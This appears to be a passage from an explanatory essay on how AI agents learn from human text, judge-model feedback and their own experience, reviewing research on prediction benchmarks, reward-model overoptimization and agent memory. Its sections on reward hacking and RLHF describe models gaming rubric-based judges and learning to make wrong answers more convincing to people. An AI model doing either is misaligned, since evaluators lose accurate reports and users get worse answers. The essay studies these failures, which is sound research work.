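Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the 1000 model, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one bad mistake, and that different players make it in different places.

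The other requirement was variety in the data. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves differed in common positions and found less variety as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes. A 2000 player presumably knows things that weaker players don't, and voting among the weaker players wouldn't reveal them. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the models removed errors, not that they found solutions beyond a human expert.

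A later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Denoising, which the chess models achieved, is the removal of errors. Selection matters when different people are good at different things. *Transcendence* includes a proof for a simple case in which each expert is right in one area and guesses in the others. Abreu and colleagues trained models on text from simulated experts and again found that several kinds of variety in the data helped.

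Chess is a favourable case because players quickly see when they have lost a queen. A false belief that makes players lose games is unlikely to survive among millions of them. In domains with little feedback, people are much less likely to notice that everyone around them is making the same mistake.

### Errors that stay in the record

Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if several judges share a misconception about what a piece of information is worth, a formula based on their judgements will contain it too.

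When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, consistency rose from 0.77 to 0.89, but G rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. If their errors in weighting the scores had been unrelated, averaging should have brought G close to 1, so they probably shared mostly the same wrong weights. Their averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a simple formula based on recorded diagnoses reached 0.44.

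One psychologist's formula did nearly as well, at 0.43. But Goldberg saw no obvious way to identify the best judge without knowing the outcomes. Neither the most consistent psychologists nor those who agreed most with the group were reliably the most accurate. A similar problem arises when a language model learns from a thousand recruiters who disagree and don't say how the hires turned out.

Some false lessons would even come with supporting data. The doctor who spread typhoid on his hands as he felt patients' tongues could have published an excellent record of predicting who would fall ill. A model trained on his case notes would learn that feeling a patient's tongue reveals who is about to get the disease. More notes from doctors who worked the same way would strengthen the pattern, but comparing his ward with one where doctors washed their hands could expose the error.

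People also choose what to write down. A company is more likely to publish an article about a brilliant hire than a forgettable one, and researchers have more reason to write up a treatment that worked than one that did nothing. Like the recruiter who sees only the people she hired, a model trained on such text would lack many of the cases it needs for comparison.

There is less direct evidence that this distorts models' judgements. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models overestimated effect sizes in social science experiments. Selective publication is one possible cause. In the paper's own tests on machine learning, models underestimated large effects, so they don't always err in the same direction.

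In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, who both work on reinforcement learning, make a more general argument against relying on the written record. They accept that imitating people can make an agent competent at many things, but they think imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas. They argue that AI companies have used, or will soon use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not in that data because nobody has made them yet.

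Silver and Sutton also argue that an agent trained on human reasoning inherits its mistakes. An agent trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and one trained 1,000 years ago by appealing to God. People moved past such explanations by running experiments and observing the results. Without similar contact with the world, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

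Their example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a program that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started from around 100,000 proofs based on human work, generated about 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Outside mathematics, they propose training agents on measured results such as exam scores, heart rates or carbon dioxide levels, and expect no shortage of them.

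Silver and Sutton are probably right that a model can't learn a fact about the world if neither the fact nor the evidence for it is in its data, but they are asking how agents could go beyond human knowledge. Physics World quotes Silver as saying that the deepest question for AI is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. An agent might beat most recruiters without learning to do that, by applying existing research consistently.

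Today's record also differs from that of 5,000 years ago because it contains many experiments. When a model learns from a clinical trial, it learns from a real-world test, even though other people ran it.

Silver and Sutton's remedy is weakest in domains with little feedback, which have nothing like AlphaProof's proof checker. They give good reasons to want more than human text, but in those domains human text may contain most of the real outcomes an agent will ever get.

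### Predicting results nobody has seen yet

Researchers have tested how much a model can learn from reading by asking it to predict experimental results that appeared after its training data ended. Experts who have not seen the results try to predict them too.

An early test was BrainBench, a 2024 neuroscience benchmark. Researchers used a language model to change the results stated in abstracts of published papers, then asked models and experts to pick out the original. The researchers concluded that models surpass human experts. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, object that the task is too easy, since even a small fine-tuned model gets over 80% right. The task also differs from a researcher's real problem, because nobody choosing an experiment sees a description of the true result beside a false one.

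Wen and colleagues instead gave models two competing ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which had performed better across several benchmarks. The 1,585 test pairs came from conference papers, and each included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended. They told the model that summarised the ideas to leave out all results, and student annotators checked the pairs against the original papers. The system could search for related research, but only papers from before the cutoff.

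Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 of the pairs. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Wen and colleagues also picked out the researcher who had done best on each topic, which is only possible with hindsight, and this group was right on 27 pairs (60.0%). With so few pairs, it is hard to be confident that the system was better than the best researchers.

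On the full test set, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before any extra training. Other leading models of the time also did about as well as guessing, even when they could consult the same papers. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners, it scored 77%. Pretraining had given the model a lot of knowledge about AI research, but it predicted well only after it had also trained on recorded outcomes. Training on outcomes was not enough by itself, since GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model with less recent knowledge, reached only 53.7% after the same fine-tuning.

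How much of each paper the summaries draw on also matters. On a sample of 600 pairs of ideas, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without any papers. (Scores can fall below 50% because Wen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the ideas.) Summaries based on abstracts lowered the score to 38.8%, while summaries of whole papers raised it to 53.0%. Abstracts usually omit the detailed comparisons that show which part of a method made the difference.

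The system might still have relied on clues that had little to do with the quality of the ideas. Among other tests, Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas and checked whether accuracy depended on the newer idea winning. Neither the names nor the ideas' age made much difference, though the system slightly preferred longer and more complex ideas. The researchers also tried 33 pairs built from ideas that had never appeared online, so the model could not have seen the results. The system got 21 right (63.6%), which is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 12.

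Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a similar pattern with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and used most of them for training. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Training and test ideas came from the same years, so the main test is weaker than Wen's at ruling out that the answers were already in a model's training data. Mule and colleagues report that the skill also transferred to newer papers from other fields and to Wen's test pairs.

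Results in the natural sciences look harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 prediction tasks in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. The tested models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, while human experts scored about 20%. The best models did slightly better than the experts, but neither group was accurate enough to replace an experiment.

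The experts were much better than the models at judging when to trust their own predictions. Both rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed around 20% whatever rating they gave. People don't always have this self-knowledge, as Kahneman's illusion of validity shows. Working scientists may acquire it by seeing how their own experiments turn out. If so, it is a part of experience that the models had not picked up from text.

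Sehwag and colleagues also found that background notes prepared by experts improved the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, while notes the models wrote for themselves often reduced it. So even a model trained on the relevant research might fail to pick out the parts that matter in a particular case.

Newer models seem to predict machine learning results reasonably well without special training. Bansal and colleagues had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, then ran the changes. The experiments were new, so their results could not have been published before. Five current models predicted how much each change would alter the score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the real effects (a correlation of 0.7). The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13.

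This is less impressive than it sounds because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, and spotting those may be easier than choosing among changes that were all meant to help. They also didn't test people. Developers now train models on large numbers of programming tasks with automatic graders, so some of this skill may come from the models' own practice and not from text.

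All of these tests also come from fields where researchers run experiments and publish the results. A developer could use Wen's method in medicine, where large studies record what happened to patients. Using it in hiring would be much harder, since few companies publish how their hires turned out.

### Written advice and first-hand practice

Outside the laboratory, people usually combine reading with practice. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied how much reading adds to practice. They asked 120 people to work out the rules of unfamiliar video games by playing them, with everything shown as coloured squares. Some players had only their own experience, while others also received written advice from an earlier player.

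They compared people with two kinds of AI system. One was a plain language model agent that read the advice and played. The other kept a set of possible rulebooks for the game and updated the probability of each one using Bayes' rule:

P(rules | play, advice) ∝ P(play | rules) × P(advice | rules) × P(rules)

The first term on the right is higher when a rulebook explains what has happened in the game so far. The second is a language model's estimate of how likely someone who believed those rules would be to write that advice. "Avoid yellow at all costs" is much more likely from a player who thinks yellow squares are deadly. The last term favours simpler rulebooks.

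Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts that players needed from 4 to 2.25, and the number the Bayesian system needed from 2.5 to 1.25. Warnings reduced deaths by between 37% and 67% in four of the games. The plain language model did not improve significantly. It had the same advice but no good way of combining it with what happened in the game. The model was a version of Llama 3.1 from 2024, and current models might do better.

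In another experiment, Colas and colleagues ran chains of ten Bayesian players, each of which had only two lives before it wrote advice for the next. Later players generally did better than the first, although performance sometimes declined in two games. One of those games had two good strategies, and a message that described only one could steer later players away from the other.

People gained little from advice in games that required fast reactions and precise movements, which supports Patel's point that nobody learns the saxophone from other people's notes. These games are only a rough test of professionals' unwritten skill, since an experienced interviewer's feel for an evasive answer isn't a motor skill. But in one fast-paced game, people also often left out of their advice important rules they had discovered and could have put into words.

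About 11% of the messages contained mistakes. In one game, a person and a Bayesian system each received a false warning that green squares were dangerous. Both avoided green for the first three rounds, while other players touched it about five times in those rounds and could see that it was harmless. A recruiter who reads that people with gaps in their careers make poor employees may do the same. If she never hires any, she won't find out that the advice was wrong, and neither will an agent that learned from what she wrote.

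## Can feedback generated by models stand in for real outcomes?

A judge model, which grades another model's work, can score all 200 applicants for a job in seconds, including those with career gaps whom a recruiter might never hire. A developer could train a hiring agent on those scores, but the judge has no more information than the recruiter about how the rejected applicants would have performed. Its scores depend on what it learned in training, which may include the same false advice about career gaps.

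### From a verdict to a change in the model

Suppose a developer is training an agent to write hiring recommendations. With GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent writes several different recommendations for the same vacancy.
2. The judge model reads each one, along with some grading instructions, and returns a score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score. (Some versions also rescale the result.)
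4. The program adjusts the agent's weights to make the above-average recommendations more likely and the below-average ones less likely, with a limit on how much it can change at once.

The program repeats this for many other vacancies. At no point does anyone have to hire an applicant and see what happens.

Because only differences within the group matter, a mistake by the judge is harmless if it shifts every score equally. Say four recommendations deserve scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so training encourages the first and discourages the last. If the judge adds 0.3 to all four, the average also rises by 0.3 and the training effect is the same. But if the judge adds 0.3 for a confident tone, and only the last recommendation has one, the scores become 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, with an average of 0.675. Training now encourages the worst recommendation and discourages two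 better ones.

A judge can also be too lenient to be useful. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a training run in which, at one stage, the judge gave full marks to all eight answers in 41.2% of groups. The model could learn nothing from the judge's scores in those groups because they were all the same.

### Where the judge gets its standards

The oldest of the common approaches is a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to give each answer a score R that predicts their choices:

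P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of answers that nobody has compared.

Developers can also write the standards down. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which people write a list of principles and language models use it to produce training examples and preferences.

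A rubric is more specific, because it lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models with rubrics of 7 to 20 items each. One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its rubric gives five points for using the right formula, five for recommending a safe partial dose and four for explaining why the full dose would be risky, along with some smaller items. The judge can check each item separately, in which case the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

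reward = (sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of all the weights)

Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give a single mark out of ten. This worked better in their tests.

A model can also criticise its own work without outside help, then revise the work or train on the criticism. The lack of outside feedback is a weakness. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models that reflected on their answers during use often failed to improve them without such feedback.

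Zhang and colleagues' own method lets an agent learn from the results of its actions without having them graded. For example, an agent that enters an invalid date while booking a flight can learn something from the resulting error message.

Most kinds of model feedback have a human counterpart. A rubric is a mark scheme, and a critique from another model resembles peer review. People learn a great deal from teachers' marks without seeing any real outcomes, so it isn't strange in principle for an agent to do the same. Teachers' marks also share some weaknesses of model feedback, since a student can learn what pleases a particular teacher.

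However, no teacher could match the volume or speed of a model's feedback. When Ye and Benton trained models directly on an expert model's scores, the expert model graded on the order of 100,000 pieces of work. A judge model can also mark the same story many times without remembering its earlier marks, which a person can't do. Claude Opus 4.1's marks for a single story had a standard deviation of four to five points out of 100, and averaging nine marks would cut that to about 1.5. In terms of the lens model, repetition moves the judge's consistency (Rs) towards 1 but doesn't change G, which measures how well the judge's use of the cues matches how they actually predict the outcome.

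### More verdicts remove noise but not bias

A numerical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer wants to know how the later performance of applicants with career gaps compares with that of similar applicants without them. The judge model underrates the first group by 0.3 points on some scale of performance, and its individual verdicts also vary with a standard deviation of 1. Real outcomes have no bias in this example, but they are noisier, with a standard deviation of 3, because luck and good managers also affect how people do. The typical error after n cases is:

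error = √(bias² + standard deviation² / n)

| Number of cases | Error using the judge's verdicts | Error using real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

With only a few cases, the judge's verdicts give a much better estimate than the same number of real outcomes, and they stay ahead until there are about 90 of each. A company that collects ten relevant outcomes a year would therefore do better to rely on the judge for about nine years, even though the judge is biased. After that, more outcomes keep reducing the error, but the error from the judge's verdicts stays at about 0.30 whether there are ten thousand of them or ten million.

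Using several judge models helps only if their biases differ. Ten models that read the same advice about career gaps may all underrate the same applicants, in the same way as the doctors who shared a false rule.

Real outcomes could correct the judge's bias, but measuring that bias to within about 0.09 takes around 1,000 outcomes, as many as it would take to answer the original question directly. The effort is worthwhile if the same bias affects many questions, for instance if the judge underrates career gaps in every occupation. User ratings, or questions about events that have since happened, could supply some of the evidence.

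The example leaves out a bias in the recruiter's outcomes, which cover only the people she hired. A judge that scores every candidate might have a smaller bias.

The example also treats the bias as fixed. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang et al., 2026) points out that a judge with the same bias towards every answer would shift all its scores by the same amount, which could not make real quality fall while the scores rise. But when the bias favours some answers over others, training produces more of whatever the judge overrates, so a small bias at the start can do much more damage by the end.

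### When the score rises and the work gets worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this damage grows. Asking people to grade enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, then optimised answers against the smaller models and measured how the "true" score changed.

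It rose at first and later fell. The formulas that fitted best use d, a measure of how far optimisation has moved the model from where it started. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.) For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the formula is:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

For reinforcement learning, it is:

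true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how much the reward model's flaws reduce it. Both scores start at zero. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers quality to 0.75, even though the reward model gives those answers higher scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

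Random noise alone would not cause this decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is the true quality plus independent noise of an ordinary kind, choosing higher scores always raises expected quality, but by less than the score rises. If noise and quality have equal variance, expected quality rises half as much as the score. The decline therefore suggests another cause, such as a reward model that overrates particular kinds of answer.

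The pattern has held up fairly well since then. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's preferences as their measure of quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a developer gains by collecting more comparisons. Their answer is that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as:

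√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the model may move, measured by KL divergence. If K is not the constraint, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, because optimising against a reward model is like picking the best of many random candidates. The best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. The formula fitted the experiments well across that range, although they selected among existing answers and did not train a model by reinforcement learning.

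They again used a model, this time with 70 billion parameters, as the measure of truth. Studies of this kind can show how a small judge model falls short of a larger one, but they can't show how far the larger model's judgments are from reality, even if they collect more of those judgments.

Rubrics were partly meant to prevent this by making the judge's standards explicit, but several studies from 2026 found the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical training run with a strong judge, after which three leading models compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging general quality without it. The judge may have applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric gave points for including certain things and left out precision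 and relevance, so the model learned to include those things at the expense of both.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even clearer split in medical consultations. Training with a rubric improved the answers' coverage by five points but reduced their appropriateness by 28, to less than half its original level. Judges from two other model families, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model. A judge from the same family as the one used in training detected less of the damage, as one would expect if related models make correlated errors. Neither study involved patients, so the evidence of harm also comes from judge models. That evidence is still useful, because judges that agree with the training score would be more likely to miss a problem than to report one that doesn't exist.

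*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, much as in the example above. In this account, reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term instead of the quality. To counter this, Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model never trains against exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training begins. Both methods make a judge harder to exploit, but neither shows how real patients or employees fared.

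Human graders have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used human approval to train models on reading and programming questions. Training made the models' wrong answers more convincing to people without making the models better at the tasks. The researchers could detect this only because the questions had known answers. In hiring, a model that was getting better at defending bad recommendations might seem to be making better ones.

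It is unclear whether current models would mislead people to the same degree. The 2026 rubric studies do not replicate the result because they tested judge models, not human graders. The closest parallel is in *OPD Before RL*, where the judge sometimes gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. The remedy was to make the judge quote supporting text before giving credit.

### Why a model can learn from its own verdicts

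Despite these failures, training on model feedback often works, partly because it can be easier to recognise good work than to produce it. Most people can tell which of two short stories is better, even if they could write neither. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, call this the generation-verification gap. They measured it by having a small model write several stories, compare them in pairs and select the best. GPT-5.2 rated the selected stories above the model's typical ones, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model.

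They then used the gap for training. A frozen copy of the original model, Qwen3-4B, compared stories by one criterion at a time, and the training program added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion always carried half the weight. With a fixed rubric, the model's win rate against the original levelled off between 55% and 65%. With changing criteria it reached about 75%, again according to GPT-5.2. Human readers preferred the new model's stories 70.5% of the time. Reader preference comes close to a real outcome for fiction, because pleasing readers is much of the point. The same method also raised scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by 14.6%, but a model graded those answers and nobody checked whether patients got better.

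In many low-feedback domains, the generation-verification gap may be small or absent, meaning that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Comparing two stories is easier than writing one, but a model judging a recruiter's prediction that an applicant will succeed has to make the same prediction. Model feedback could still make a recommendation clearer or catch a misread CV, but there is less reason to expect it to improve the prediction.

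### What the reported gains depend on

Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that outside information matters as much as the form of the feedback. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with training on the judge's overall score out of ten, their best rubric method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

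The smaller of these gains, on GPQA-Diamond, is more reliable because it was measured against known answers rather than a judge's opinion. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader of the answers. It graded them on criteria that physicians had written, but a model trained to satisfy GPT-4o-mini had an obvious advantage.

A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench questions separated the effect of rubrics from that of reference answers. A simple mark out of ten led to a score of 23.9%, and showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer led to almost the same score, 32.0%. Rubrics based on a reference answer reached 35.9%, slightly ahead of those written by people, at 34.8%. The reference answers supplied knowledge that the judge might not have applied by itself, and hiring may have no comparable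 source.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which combining rubrics with checkable answers worked better than using either alone. Combining them seems sensible wherever part of a job can be checked.

Ye and Benton studied how much a small amount of expert feedback can help. Their method trains a model against a weak grader, stops when real quality starts to fall, collects written feedback from an expert and updates the grader before continuing. They tested it on short stories written by Qwen3-8B and on plans for AI safety experiments written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, gave the feedback in place of a human expert and also measured success.

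The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the result of training directly on the expert model's scores.

| How the weak grader used expert feedback | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It had none | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in its instructions | Up to 35%, with about 50 times less expert feedback | About 35%, with about 30 times less |
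| Fine-tuning on the feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times less, 100% with 3 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |

With the stronger model, Haiku 4.5, putting the feedback into the grader's instructions no longer helped, and the grader did slightly better without it. Fine-tuning kept its advantage. Written comments also mattered. When Ye and Benton trained the Qwen3-8B grader only on the expert's numerical scores, quality began to fall within 200 steps of each update. They ran each method only once or twice, so small differences mean little.

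In a low-feedback domain, this method would let an agent learn much more from each hour of an expert's time, but it would not make the expert's judgments more accurate. An agent could learn from an experienced stockbroker's comments in a tenth of the usual time, and those comments could still be wrong about which shares will rise.

### Learning by talking to other agents

*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (Bailey, 2025) tried to improve agents on questions that have no agreed answer. Seven agents with different outlooks, including an environmental scientist, a macroeconomist and an advocate for indigenous rights, discussed nine questions about carbon markets for five rounds each. The models' weights did not change. After each round the agents wrote reflections, and in some versions they could use these to edit parts of their instructions, such as their priorities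 and debating style.

Afterwards, agents with the same outlook but different training answered a common set of questions, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in each pair. Among agents based on Qwen3-30b, those that could remember, search the web and edit their instructions reached an Elo rating of 1316, compared with 1143 for the untrained version. On the usual interpretation of Elo ratings, GPT-4.1 would choose the trained agent's answer about 73% of the time. The gap was similar for agents based on o4-mini, at 1278 compared with 1094. Memory without the ability to edit instructions made no difference to the Qwen agents but helped the o4-mini ones.

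People checked a fifth of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4.1 80% of the time. This suggests that they also found the trained agents' answers more impressive, but it doesn't show that the answers were better advice. The grading instructions gave the most weight to depth and sophistication, and nobody can say which agent's carbon policy would work. In its notes after one round, the environmental scientist agent planned to use less academic jargon and to answer objections before its opponents raised them. Those changes would make an argument more persuasive whether or not it was right. Bailey's experiment is therefore good evidence that dialogue can make agents more articulate, but only weak evidence of greater expertise.

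### Learning from what happens next

Zhang and colleagues' early experience method replaces some of the missing feedback by having an agent learn from the results of its own actions, which nobody has to score. The method starts with expert demonstrations, such as records of somebody shopping on a website. At each step, the agent proposes several actions that the expert did not take, tries them and records what happens. It then either learns to predict what each action leads to, or writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better and trains on that explanation.

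Zhang and colleagues tested both methods with three small models on eight benchmarks, which included household tasks, travel planning and web browsing. Both methods did better than imitating the experts alone in every case, by 0.6 to 18.4 percentage points. The largest gain was on a simulated shopping site, where the success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. On the same site, a different model trained with early experience on an eighth of the demonstrations did better than one that imitated all of them. The researchers measured success by whether agents completed the benchmark tasks (or, on one test, by how closely their answers matched the correct ones), which is stronger evidence than a judge's preference.

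In one comparison, a model wrote explanations for the experts' actions and then trained on them. When it wrote them without trying any alternative actions, its success rate on the shopping site fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. When it first tried the alternatives and saw what happened, its success rate rose to 58.2%. The model generated its own explanations in both cases, but only in the second did they have to fit something it had observed.

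The method has two limits in low-feedback domains. It relies on the expert's action being better, so if the expert was wrong, the agent will produce a plausible defence of the mistake and learn from that defence. It also captures only immediate effects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a website may accept a form without showing whether all the information was correct. A hiring agent could learn that an application form requires a phone number or that an interview invitation went to a dead address, but it would get no error message after rejecting a good applicant.

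## What agents lose and gain by starting each task afresh

An agent that enters an invalid date while booking a flight sees the error message while the form is still open, but an agent that recommends a job applicant has usually finished its task long before anyone knows how the new employee turned out. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that when agents work on long projects, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

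Patel considers this the main handicap of agents at work. It should matter even more where feedback is late, because a result that arrives after a year teaches nothing unless something connects it to the original decision. For a hiring agent, that takes four steps:

1. During the episode, the software saves the applicant's file, the agent's recommendation and its reasons.
2. The record includes something, such as an application number, that will match the employee's appraisal a year later.
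3. When the appraisal arrives, the company starts a new episode, or runs an ordinary program, to compare it with the recommendation.
4. The lesson goes somewhere that later episodes will read.

A recruiter does a rough version of this without planning it when she happens to hear that a new employee is struggling and thinks back to his interview. A company has to plan it for an agent, but the four steps only involve keeping records, and they produce better evidence than a recruiter's memory.

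The records also have to last. In the earlier example of applicants with career gaps, bringing the typical error down to 0.30 took about 100 real outcomes. A company that gets ten outcomes a year would need to keep the details of its first cases for a decade.

### Ways to carry experience forward

A language model can draw on an earlier task only through its weights or its context. Most substitutes for memory work by choosing what to put in the context.

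| Method | What it keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The full history, word for word | Anything beyond the limit on the model's input |
| Summary | The main points of a long history | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Notes | Whatever the agent chose to write down | The evidence behind a conclusion |
| Retrieval | A large store of past material, from which a search picks a few items | Anything the search fails to find |
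| Offline review of logs | Corrected and reorganised notes | Anything missing from the logs, including outcomes that nobody recorded |
| Weight updates | A lasting change in how the model responds | The link between a habit and the episode that caused it |

Summaries are a particular problem when outcomes come late, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide to these methods, calls a summary a "lossy boundary". A summary of a job interview might leave out that the applicant had never managed anyone, which could explain a year later why he failed in the job. Some software prompts the agent to save important information to a file before the history is compressed, but the agent still has to guess what will be important.

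Offline review means going back over the records between episodes. Anthropic launched a version called dreaming in May 2026. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions and stored memories, then revises the memories. It can read up to 100 sessions at a time, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, and it writes a new set of memories without changing the old one. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that developers can also trace a memory to the session that produced it, which nobody can do with a recruiter's hunch about career gaps.

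Stored memories can also move from one agent to another, whereas a retiring recruiter can pass on her files but takes much of her knowledge with her. *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared bank of lessons that agents could consult without any change to their weights. Adding lessons from a second agent system raised the first system's average score by 2.1 to 3.2 points across eleven benchmarks.

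Updating a model's weights comes closest to the way experience changes a person, because the model no longer has to look up what it learned. But weight updates are hard to inspect or undo, and if the developer doesn't know how tasks turned out, it would have to train on scores from judge models or people.

### A benchmark for learning from experience

The obvious way to test an agent's memory is to give it a series of problems and see whether its scores rise. But scores can also rise because the later problems are easier, and a strong agent can score well throughout without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, avoided this by running each system on the same problems with and without access to its earlier episodes. They call the difference gain:

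gain = score with earlier episodes − score on the same problem without them

To compare different kinds of work, they divide a system's average gain by the largest gain it could have made:

share of available gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

Suppose an agent scores 0.3 on average when it starts afresh and 0.5 when it can use its experience, and the maximum score is 1. Experience has given it 0.2 of a possible 0.7 improvement, or about 29%.

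The benchmark has six series of problems, each with a hidden structure that a model could not know from pretraining and would have to discover as it worked. Two or three experts reviewed each series to check that it was realistic and that an agent with memory should improve. The simplest system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning, did best overall. It kept the whole history in the model's context. The last column gives its results, calculated from Asawa and colleagues' raw scores.

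| Series | Problems | What there is to learn | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 12 | How demand for different kinds of furniture grows in each city | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | How an unfamiliar database names and stores things | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent for now | 24% |
| Software engineering | 19 | Where the important code is in two projects, and how to test it | 23% |
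| Disease forecasting | 20 | Which traits predict survival across five studies | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | 3% |

The average is 25.4%, but nearly half of that comes from sales forecasting. The other five series average only 16%.

The database series illustrates what an agent has to remember. The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews, using a database with cryptic names and inconsistent conventions. For example, prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

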